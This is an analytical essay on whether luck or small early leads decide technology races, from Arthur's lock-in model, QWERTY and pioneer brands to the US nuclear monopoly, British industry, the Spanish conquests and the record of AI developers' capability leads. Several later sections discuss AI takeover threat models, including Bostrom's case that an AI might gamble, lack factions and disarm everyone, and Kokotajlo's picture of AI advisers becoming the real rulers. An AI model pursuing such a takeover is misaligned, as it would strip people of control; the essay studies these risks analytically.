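Suppose buyers choose between technologies A and B, each buyer's preference is worth 20, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value. Once either technology is 11 adopters ahead, even people who prefer the other one buy it, and its lead can only grow. Before that, A's lead is equally likely to go up or down by one with each buyer. On average, it takes 121 buyers for one technology to lock in the market. If A gets 5 ahead, its chance of winning is 73 percent. Each sale changes that chance by about 4.5 percentage points until the market locks in, and later sales have no effect on it.

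One technology is certain to take the whole market if the benefit from adoption keeps growing until it outweighs anybody's original preference. Economists call this unbounded increasing returns. If earlier adopters could never add more than 16 in this example, nobody would switch, and A and B would each keep about half of the buyers.

Arthur also showed that the winner needn't be the better technology in the long run. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. If buyers have no other preferences and care only about present value, they will all choose A. After 100 sales A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 with as many sales. Anyone who knew these numbers could have predicted that A would win, so the success of a worse technology doesn't prove that chance decided the contest.

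### Eight histories of one music market

Nobody can rerun the history of a real market to see whether the same product would win again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts came close in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by building a music website and running eight copies of its market at the same time. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with American teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by obscure bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it for free.

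About a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers ran two such experiments, each with about 700 people per world. The songs appeared in random order in the first experiment, while in the second the most popular songs in each world were at the top of the page.

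They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same market share and close to 1 if one song has nearly all the downloads. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. For example, the difference is 3 percentage points for a song with 2 percent of the downloads in one world and 5 percent in another.

The worlds would have differed somewhat even without social influence, because the average song in the first experiment had only about 17 downloads per world. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measured how much the halves differed. The worlds differed more than the halves did. In both experiments, downloads were also spread more unequally among songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Inequality and unpredictability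 were both higher in the second experiment, which listed popular songs first. The page layout may not explain the whole increase, because the two experiments drew somewhat different people (36 percent of participants were female in the first and 74 percent in the second), though the researchers doubted that this difference mattered much.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, and better songs still did better on average in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Middling songs varied most in rank, but the best songs varied most in market share, so even a song that was almost sure to do fairly well might or might not become a big hit.

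Seeing other people's choices also made success look more deserved than it was. Participants within a world seemed to agree more about which songs were good, even though the songs' popularity varied more between worlds. Someone who saw only one world would probably conclude that its top song won because people liked it best.

Less popular songs could survive easily on the website because participants could download several songs for free. The researchers expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics.

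### Did luck choose the QWERTY keyboard?

Economists have argued for forty years about whether something similar happened to the typewriter. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls Christopher Sholes the fifty-second man to invent the machine. Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the metal arms that printed the letters from jamming. The gun maker Remington took over production in 1873, but sales were slow, and the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. By then rivals had found ways to print without those arms, and some of them used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row had ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

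Touch typing changed the typewriter market in the late 1880s because its inventors developed it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most employers had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap, so rival manufacturers adopted Remington's layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David thought QWERTY's early lead was very small but that expectations may have magnified it, since a keyboard can win just because buyers expect it to. He concluded that the industry had standardized on "the wrong system".

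His evidence that it was wrong included US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the layout August Dvorak patented in 1932. Typists who retrained on it became so much faster that the training paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and the ergonomic research and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* recounts that Liebowitz and Margolis found serious flaws in the Navy study, and that a government test in 1956 failed to confirm its results. Research up to the 1970s showed little or no advantage for Dvorak.

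The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later looked in the laboratory for lock-in to an inferior product and found no cases. They concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, in a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

Galbraith and Kay (2025) go further in *Hidden in Plain Sight* and deny that the QWERTY layout was an accident. On the early machine, an arm was likely to jam if its neighbour had just moved, so a good layout kept letters that often follow each other apart. Kay had counted the letter pairs likely to cause jams in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. QWERTY produced 146 of them and Dvorak's layout 2,358. QWERTY was close to the best possible layout for the machine Sholes was building.

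This is good evidence that Sholes and his partner had sound reasons for their layout, but David never claimed that they placed the letters at random. His argument is about why the layout survived after jamming had stopped being a problem. Showing that QWERTY is about as good as its rivals doesn't refute him either, because early luck is most likely to decide the winner when the contestants are equally good. To rule out luck, someone would have to show that QWERTY would have won even if the first touch typists had learned on an Ideal keyboard. The critics have a much better case against David's claim that the market chose badly. The laboratory results and the music experiment also suggest that luck mostly decides between contestants of similar quality.

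### How often the first company keeps its lead

If small early advantages usually decided markets, the first company to sell a product should often end up leading its market. Studies in the 1980s seemed to confirm this, finding that these pioneers held about 30 percent of their markets on average. But the studies' databases contained only surviving businesses, and one of the main databases relied on companies to say whether they had been pioneers, which 52 percent said they had.

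*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) tried to correct this by studying about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using articles and books written, where possible, when the product was new. This often changed which company counted as first. For instance, a financial magazine in the 1960s credited Howard Johnson's, rather than McDonald's, with pioneering restaurant franchising. About 30 manufacturers were already in the office copier market when Xerox entered it in 1959.

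Fourteen categories, such as soap and flour, were too old for anyone to identify the pioneer. In the other 36, Golder and Tellis compared the pioneer with the "early leader", the company with the largest market share when sales first began to grow quickly:

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

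The pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19 percent, so leaving out the failures explains about half of the difference between 10 percent and the earlier figure of 30 percent. The choice of products doesn't seem to explain the poor results, because Golder and Tellis chose 12 of the categories from a list of brands with long-lasting leads and another 7 because they had famous pioneers.

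The pioneers did hardly better than a brand picked at random, which would lead roughly 10 percent of the time in a category of about ten brands. Early leaders entered the market 13 years after the pioneer on average, or 5 years in categories that began after the Second World War. Tellis told the Los Angeles Times in 1996 that success depended on seeing that a market would be big and being willing to invest in it.

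That advice goes beyond the evidence. Golder and Tellis identified pioneers by when they entered the market but early leaders by their success, which excludes the possibly thousands of companies that entered late with vision and money but never led. The study also didn't measure luck, so it can't show how many early leaders were merely lucky.

Still, the figures fit Arthur's model reasonably well. In that model, the first sale by itself helps a company little, and success depends on being ahead when buyers start to follow the crowd. More than half of the companies that led at roughly that point were still leading decades later.

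### Whether something is invented and who invents it first

If Sholes was the fifty-second inventor of the typewriter, the world would presumably have had typewriters without him. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, another sociologist, reported in 1961 on 264 such cases. He suspected that many discoveries had only one discoverer because others working on them stopped when they heard the news.

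Suppose ten teams are working on the same problem and each has a 20 percent chance of solving it within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent, but each team has only a 9 percent chance of being first. If one team gives up, the chance of a solution falls only to 87 percent. A solution is therefore very likely, but which team finds it first is largely a matter of chance.

The lists of Ogburn, Thomas and Merton can't show how common simultaneous invention is, because they include only cases that somebody noticed. *The structure of invention* (2007) cautions that the process of invention varies widely, with some technologies coming from one person working alone and others from several groups.

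Coming second can also be worth a lot or very little. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races between teams of structural biologists to work out the same protein's structure, and estimated that the losing paper still got about 45 percent of the citations. Golder and Tellis list both Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell as having developed a telephone in 1876, but Bell's company came to dominate the industry, after a legal settlement in which it agreed to pay Western Union, the telegraph company, 20 percent of its revenues for 17 years. A patent lets its owner keep others out, while anyone can use a published scientific result. So when two inventors finish almost together, one can still take nearly everything if something other than the head start protects the winner.

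### The hardware lottery

Luck can also affect which research ideas succeed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit them may look like a failure for years. Neural networks, the best-known winner in AI, took off when researchers ran them on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed mainly for video games. Hooker expects the problem to get worse, because chips designed for one kind of work make it more expensive to try anything else.

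*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Engineers now optimize chips for transformers, so a rival method such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps, may lack efficient hardware even if it would be better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware too, because writing software for new kinds of chips before they are widely available helps create a market for them. Neither paper tests whether a neglected method would have won on chips that suited it, and such a test would be expensive.

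This kind of luck favours methods more directly than companies. Developers that buy the same chips and use the same methods share the luck. A developer gains on its rivals only if it has already committed to the method that the chips turn out to favour, or if it designs its own chips. The result also becomes easier to predict once the chips exist, so the luck that remains is mainly that a method wins because it suits the chips rather than on its merits.

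### What changes when the contestants are AI developers

Songs and keyboards spread because people copied one another or wanted to use what others used. AI developers benefit from some of this too. Investors may fund the company they expect to win, and the money then helps it win, much as David thought expectations helped QWERTY. But a developer's progress also depends on computing power, money and secrets, which change the contest in different directions.

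Money makes early luck easier to reverse. Nobody can buy balls in Pólya's process, but if they could, a rich supporter of blue could add 50 blue balls to an urn with 60 red and 40 blue and take the lead at once. A large company or a government can do something like this by paying for data centres and hiring a rival's staff. But computing power is scarcer than downloads. When a listener downloads one song, the other 47 are still available to the next visitor, whereas a chip that one developer has bought is unavailable to the others, so early success that pays for chips can hold rivals back directly.

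Secrecy could make a pioneer's lead last longer than Golder and Tellis's figures suggest, because later entrants in their study could often learn from the pioneer's product and mistakes.

AI development also involves fewer and larger decisions than Arthur's example, where the market is settled after about 121 small choices and many of the accidents cancel out. A handful of investors and governments could settle a race between laboratories, so a single misjudgment would matter more.

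Whether the race is more like the ordinary urn or the one with squares depends on how much a better AI helps its owner compared with everyone else. The size of this advantage also separated most of Sytsma's runs. The keyboard market and the music website are no guide to it, because a popular song doesn't help its band write a better one.

The followers in Golder and Tellis's study also had more time to catch up than an AI developer's rivals might have. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years before another company overtook it. The takeoff that Davidson predicted lasts only about four years, so a developer that kept its lead as long as the typical pioneer in household goods would still be ahead at the end.

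## Historical cases of large technological leads

A technological lead may be worth much more to a state than to a company, because a state can use force, while a lead in soap or office copiers gives a company no power over other people. Three examples are common in arguments about superintelligence: the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, Britain's lead in industry, and the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru.

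### The American nuclear monopoly

Experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb, as Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. For much of that time it had very few. The US Department of Energy (1993) published official totals for each year, and Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher ones:

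| Year | Warheads (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons (Department of Energy) | Warheads (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The two series differ by a factor of two or more in some years, but in both, more than four fifths of the 1949 arsenal was added in 1948 and 1949.

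The United States would also have had trouble using these weapons. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter by the political scientist Paul Avey, describes the problems. From 1946 to mid-1948, the country had only 30 to 35 bombers that could carry a nuclear weapon, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. In 1948, a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and the available crews could get only two ready per day. At that rate, preparing the 50 bombs in the Department of Energy's count would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a simulated attack, and no bomber crew hit its target.

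Meanwhile, the Soviet army was far stronger in Europe. It had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. The British estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster ten. American planners expected the Soviets to overrun continental Europe in two to six months. David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes a May 1949 report by a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Under the war plan that followed, the Americans would have lost Western Europe and then fought their way back in, as they did in 1944.

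By Bostrom's definition, then, the United States had no decisive strategic advantage for most of the monopoly, and probably at no point during it.

The American nuclear monopoly did have some influence on Soviet behavior. In August 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan. Truman refused, and the Soviet military forbade its own ships and aircraft to approach Hokkaido. In 1946 Stalin withdrew his troops from Iran and dropped his demands on Turkey. Avey thinks fear of the bomb partly explains this caution, though he admits there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed the bomb during their most serious confrontation with the Americans, over Berlin.

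The Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, although none had been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Soviets lifted the blockade after an airlift defeated it, but they kept control of Eastern Europe. Holloway argues that the bomb made Stalin more careful about war and also less willing to compromise, because he feared that any concession would look weak and invite more pressure.

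### Why the United States did not try to keep its monopoly

Some prominent people wanted the United States to act while it was still the only nuclear power. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviets with war, hoping this would make them accept world government or international control of atomic energy. Perkins (1994) distinguishes this conditional proposal from a plain call for war. The mathematician John von Neumann was a prominent advocate of preventive war, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on the fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

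The idea was widespread among military planners too. Gentile explains that they were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. Historians still disagree about how strong the temptation was. Marc Trachtenberg thinks it was much stronger than many scholars realised, but two of the three reviewers who discussed his work for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians of international relations, thought he pushed the point a little too far.

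The peaceful alternative was international control. In early 1946, American officials and scientists wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no country could veto. Stalin could see that the United States and its friends would outvote him. He would also have had to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the Americans would give up their own bombs later. The negotiations lasted until the Soviet test in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

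*Historical Trends on Preemption* says that the most important reason the United States didn't exploit its nuclear monopoly was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. The weakness of the arsenal must have mattered too. An attack in 1947 would have used up thirteen bombs and started a land war that the Americans expected to lose at first.

Bostrom uses the case to ask whether a leader with a decisive advantage would form a singleton. In Dialogue Review's summary, he gives several reasons why people might hold back. Few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. The winning side may also fear that it will split later, like the bloc that Davidson considered. A nuclear first strike would also have killed an enormous number of people. Bostrom thinks many of these obstacles would not apply to an AI, which might be willing to gamble, would have no internal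 factions and might be able to disarm everyone without killing anyone.

This argument is about whether a leader would be willing to take control of the world. If the United States couldn't have done so, its restraint is weak evidence of what a leader would do if it could. The case is better evidence against the simpler idea that a four-year monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon is enough to bring control. Bostrom's contrast also fits an AI that acts on its own behalf better than one that takes orders, because the people in charge of a superintelligence would still have their own quarrels and fear of losing everything.

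### How the monopoly ended

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists were under pressure to work quickly, so they copied the design for their first bomb (*David Holloway's Interview*, Nuclear Museum, 2018).

It is uncertain how much time spying saved the Soviets. Gordon Dean, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated one to two years in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a 1950 newspaper report. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, thinks the time saved is quite difficult to quantify. The Soviets independently repeated all the work, and most of the effort in building a bomb goes into making the plutonium or enriched uranium, which they largely had to work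 out how to do themselves.

If Dean was right, the Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951 without the spies. The Department of Energy counts 170 American warheads in 1949, 299 in 1950 and 438 in 1951. The spies may therefore have ended the American monopoly just as it was becoming militarily useful. The spying depended on the private decisions of a few volunteers, including Ted Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he decided to pass on secrets.

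But the Soviet Union also depended on uranium, and in August 1945 it didn't know where it would get enough. That December, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium, but he overestimated how scarce uranium was. A Soviet team had already found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, thought this had saved a year on his first reactor. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in their own zone of Germany. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

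Chance had less to do with who first got the monopoly. Physicists in several countries were following the same lines of research. Before the German invasion stopped their work in 1941, two Soviet scientists had calculated that a bomb needed only about 10 kilograms of uranium. Britain decided to build a bomb that same year and then joined the American project. The United States finished first mainly because it had money and industry to spare and no fighting on its mainland. So a forecaster in 1942 could reasonably have picked the winner, but would have found it much harder to predict how long its monopoly would last.

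### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead in industry lasted several decades and came from thousands of separate inventions. In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how much of the world's manufacturing each country did:

| Year | United Kingdom | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 32.8% |
| 1800 | 4.3% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 33.3% |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 29.8% |
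| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 19.7% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% | 6.2% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% | 3.6% |

The early figures are rough, but the pattern is clear enough. Even at its peak, Britain made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. That was still remarkable for a country with less than 3 percent of the world's people. (The 8 percent that Davidson used is Britain's share of all output, including farming.)

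Britain tried to keep its methods secret by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and restricting machinery exports into the 1840s. Kokotajlo notes that spies and entrepreneurs still got blueprints and expertise out of the country. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorised the design of its spinning machines, sailed to America in 1789 and had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

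Kokotajlo reasonably thinks an AI project would be much easier to keep secret than a whole economy, because it has fewer people and factories to watch. But Slater and Fuchs each leaked a great deal of information, and one such person is enough to leak a small project's secrets.

Britain was lucky to be first with some inventions, but they didn't keep it ahead and ended up helping other countries more. William Perkin discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye by accident in London in 1856, while he was trying to make quinine, but by 1913 German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. In the 1870s Sidney Gilchrist Thomas, a clerk in a London police court, found a way to make good steel from ore that contained phosphorus. Germany had access to far more of this ore than Britain, and by the mid-1890s it was also making more steel.

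### How much power the lead gave Britain

By 1913 Britain ruled nearly a quarter of the world's population. Its industry clearly helped. Steam-powered gunboats, for instance, were useful in the war of 1839 to 1842, in which Britain forced China to open more ports and give up Hong Kong. But a good part of the empire came before Britain's industrial lead and can't have resulted from it. The East India Company won control of Bengal after the battle of Plassey in 1757, when Britain had only about 2 percent of the world's manufacturing.

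Britain also never gained control over the other industrial powers. Kokotajlo argues that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others hadn't stood in the way. He is probably about right, except about Japan, which had just defeated Russia. Britain could dominate countries several generations behind it in weapons and industry, but not Germany or the United States, which were a few decades behind at most.

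The British case suggests that if several AI developers stay close in capability, they would limit each other's power, but people without access to comparable AI could still end up under the control of one developer or another.

### Was Britain lucky to be first?

Economic historians disagree about how much luck explains why Britain industrialised first. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz gave luck the largest role. He argued that the richest part of China, the Yangzi Delta, was about as prosperous as England until late in the eighteenth century. England then had the advantage of coal close to its industrial centres, while most of China's coal was in the northwest, far from the delta. Flooding in many British mines was also an advantage, because it gave their owners a use for early steam engines, which wasted so much fuel that they were hardly worth running anywhere except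 at a coal mine.

The other advantage was land in the Americas. Pomeranz calculated that replacing the American cotton Britain imported in 1830 with wool would have required almost 23 million acres for sheep. Britain did nothing to earn its coal, but that advantage was not random in 1770, because anyone with a good geological map could have seen who had coal. The American land is different, because Europeans obtained it by conquest and used slaves to grow the cotton.

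In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argues that Britain's lead came from high wages and cheap coal. A machine that saved labour and burned fuel could pay for itself there when it would have lost money elsewhere. He estimated that a spinning jenny, an early machine for making yarn, earned a return of 38 percent a year in England, 2.5 percent in France and a negative return in India. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider later found that English hand spinners earned much less than Allen had assumed, which weakens this example.

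Allen's account also explains how Britain's own improvements to the steam engine ended its lead. British engineers kept making the engine more efficient, until it used so little coal that it became profitable in countries where coal was expensive.

Joel Mokyr puts more weight on ideas and institutions. In *The Enlightened Economy* (2009), he describes a culture in which scientists, manufacturers and craftsmen shared useful knowledge and expected it to improve the world. Much of this culture was common to western Europe, but Britain had unusually many mechanics who could turn an idea into a working machine. If he is right, it is easier to imagine France or Belgium industrializing first than China.

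Nicholas Crafts had already made the case for chance more directly in 1977. He pointed out that England and France might have had similar prospects in the eighteenth century, and that England doesn't have to have had better prospects just because it was the first to industrialize. The strongest of the three developers in the patent race, after all, lost half the time. England and France competed only once, so nobody can infer the odds from the result.

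These explanations can be combined. Coal, wages and skilled mechanics meant that only a few places could have industrialized first, so no accident in 1770 would have put Portugal ahead. Luck may have partly decided the order among those few.

### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests are the strongest historical example of a small group taking over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Two years later he held its capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and took the emperor, Atahualpa, hostage at their first meeting.

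Kokotajlo discusses both in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He wanted to answer people who think an AI could take over the world only if it had godlike technology or more resources than everyone else combined. The Spaniards had neither. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said their guns took two minutes to reload and many soldiers swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

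He thinks better strategy and diplomacy made up the difference. In his account, conquest consists largely of persuading people to obey, and each victory brings new allies for the next fight. He suggests an AI takeover might look like a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, and that the winning side's advisers could be the real rulers by the end.

The size of the Spaniards' technological lead depends on how it is measured. Measured in time, it was enormous, since nobody in the Americas was smelting iron or riding horses. But the Spaniards' enemies could seize technology they couldn't make themselves. Within five years of Atahualpa's capture, Inca rebels were using Spanish weapons and their leader was riding a horse.

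Historians object that the familiar story leaves out most of the people who fought. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés began the final attack on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so roughly one soldier in a hundred was Spanish. A reader cited Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* on this point in the discussion of his talk. The peoples of Mexico were often hostile to one another and looked for allies against whichever local power was strongest. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, saw the Spaniards as useful recruits for their own war.

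The Spaniards also took control more slowly than the famous dates suggest. For years they governed through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. In Peru, the puppet emperor they had installed rebelled and destroyed four columns of reinforcements, and the Spaniards didn't complete their conquest until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

These objections change the story, but it is still partly relevant. The allies supplied most of the force, yet the Spaniards ended up dominant and later broke their treaties with them. Someone who worries about AI takeover could reasonably find this more alarming than a purely military victory.

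### Disease and luck in the conquests

Matthew Barnett raised the objection that gave Kokotajlo the most trouble. Commenting on the essay, he argued that Old World epidemics explain the conquests better than technology or strategy does. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his successor. Two of Huayna Capac's surviving sons then fought a civil war, which one of them, Atahualpa, had just won when Pizarro arrived. Barnett added that many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas, but Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans were less vulnerable to European diseases.

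Kokotajlo first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this concession after reading three long histories. His main counterexample is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand soldiers, and neither plague nor civil war helped him.

However, Albuquerque wanted only ports, and he failed to take one of the most important, Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea. His is the only example without an epidemic, and also the only one in which nobody conquered a large empire. It supports the claim that a small force can take valuable positions from much richer states, but it doesn't show that Cortés or Pizarro would have won without smallpox.

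Luck played a large part in who did the conquering. Cortés was acting illegally, and the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with an army twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his own force. According to the traditional account, somebody in Narváez's army brought smallpox to Mexico, where it killed the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan a few months before. Narváez later led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four of them are known to have survived.

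It is much less clear that luck decided whether Spaniards would conquer Mexico and Peru at all. After Europeans reached the Americas, they kept sending expeditions and spreading diseases. If Cortés had died in 1520, another commander could have tried again a few years later against a weaker enemy. As with the inventions that several people made independently, Spanish conquest may have been likely even though success by these particular commanders was not.

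### The limits of these comparisons

People choose historical examples for their memorable outcomes, which distorts the sample. Kokotajlo says he found Albuquerque by predicting that there would be a third conqueror like Cortés and Pizarro in the same period, then searching online for about twenty minutes. Making the prediction first was a sensible precaution, but he was searching for successes. Asked about failures, he said that perhaps six to twelve Spanish parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved or otherwise died, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly died too. He answers the charge of cherry-picking by arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell, so there were no comparable failures to leave out.

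That reply deals with selection within the Americas, but it leaves only two cases, and they weren't independent. Pizarro's strategy resembled Cortés's, and he probably learned from it. Smallpox also weakened both empires. A proper test would start with a list of every large technological lead, including those forgotten because nothing came of them, much as Golder and Tellis looked for pioneers that had failed.

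Three cases in which a large technological lead did not produce a world ruler are too few to show that such an outcome is unlikely. If each lead independently had a 30 percent chance of giving its holder control of the world, the probability that none of the three did so would be about one in three. At 60 percent each, the probability that none did would still be about 6 percent.

None of these technologies improved itself in the way that AI might. Britain's industrial technology had a mild form of this feedback, because steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal and machine tools made better machine tools. But the British economy grew by only about 2 percent a year, which gave other countries decades to copy what worked. The nuclear and industrial leads are therefore weak evidence about a lead that widens over a few months, which is the case that worries Bostrom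 and Kokotajlo most. These cases may also overstate how much power a lead in AI would give, since none of the leaders faced a rival that already had nuclear weapons.

The leaders in all three cases also needed many people to cooperate. Truman needed aircrews and a public that would support a war. Britain held India with an army of mostly Indian soldiers, and Cortés could not have taken Tenochtitlan without the Tlaxcalans. Those people could refuse or change sides, and sometimes they did. No leader in history has had obedient machines as soldiers and workers, which would remove this problem.

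## What the competition among AI developers shows so far

Competition among today's AI developers is only a few years old, but it's a closer comparison than any of these historical cases because these companies are trying to build superintelligence.

### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the capability index that Cunningham and colleagues used. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held the index's record for about a year, and Epoch AI notes that no model has held it as long since. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the record changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder.

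In eight of those 17 cases, OpenAI was replacing its own model. The other nine moved the record to a different company, always OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The dates and scores in Epoch's table give these periods:

| Leading company | Model that took the lead | Date | Points above the old record | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 0.3 | 40 |
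| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 1.1 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 1.2 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 6.6 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 2.0 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.4 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 2.8 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 2.0 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 0.8 | 86 |

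Anthropic's most recent lead ended on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch scored at 167. By then OpenAI had led for 1,020 of 1,269 days (80 percent), Anthropic for 210 and Google for 39. OpenAI lost the lead five times and regained it within 86 days each time.

The pattern of records doesn't look like the result of a lottery. If the three companies had been equally likely to set each new record, the chance that one of them would set at least 12 of the 17, as OpenAI did, would be about 1 in 180. That figure somewhat exaggerates OpenAI's superiority, because a company that releases models more often sets more records. OpenAI's lead could also have come from early luck, which can have lasting effects, as in Pólya's urn.

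Most of the leads were small. In five of the nine changes of company, the new record was at most two points above the old one. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so two points equal about seven weeks of progress. Leads this small are also within the margin of error. Epoch's 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 is 159 to 166, and GPT-5.5 Pro, the model it displaced, scored 161.7. In another edition of Epoch's scores, GPT-5.5 Pro stays ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. ProPakistani, reporting Epoch's ranking in June, has Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of company up to November 2026, compared with ten up to September by the dates above. New models in the autumn and revised scores may each explain some of the difference.

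The time a follower takes to catch up with the leader is just as sensitive to small differences in score. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.06, and no rival beat that until Gemini 3 Pro did seven months later. But xAI's Grok 4 had reached 146.91 after 84 days. OpenAI's lead therefore lasted either seven months or less than three, depending on whether a gap of 0.15 points counts. OpenAI's other leads since 2024 have mostly lasted between one and four months by this measure.

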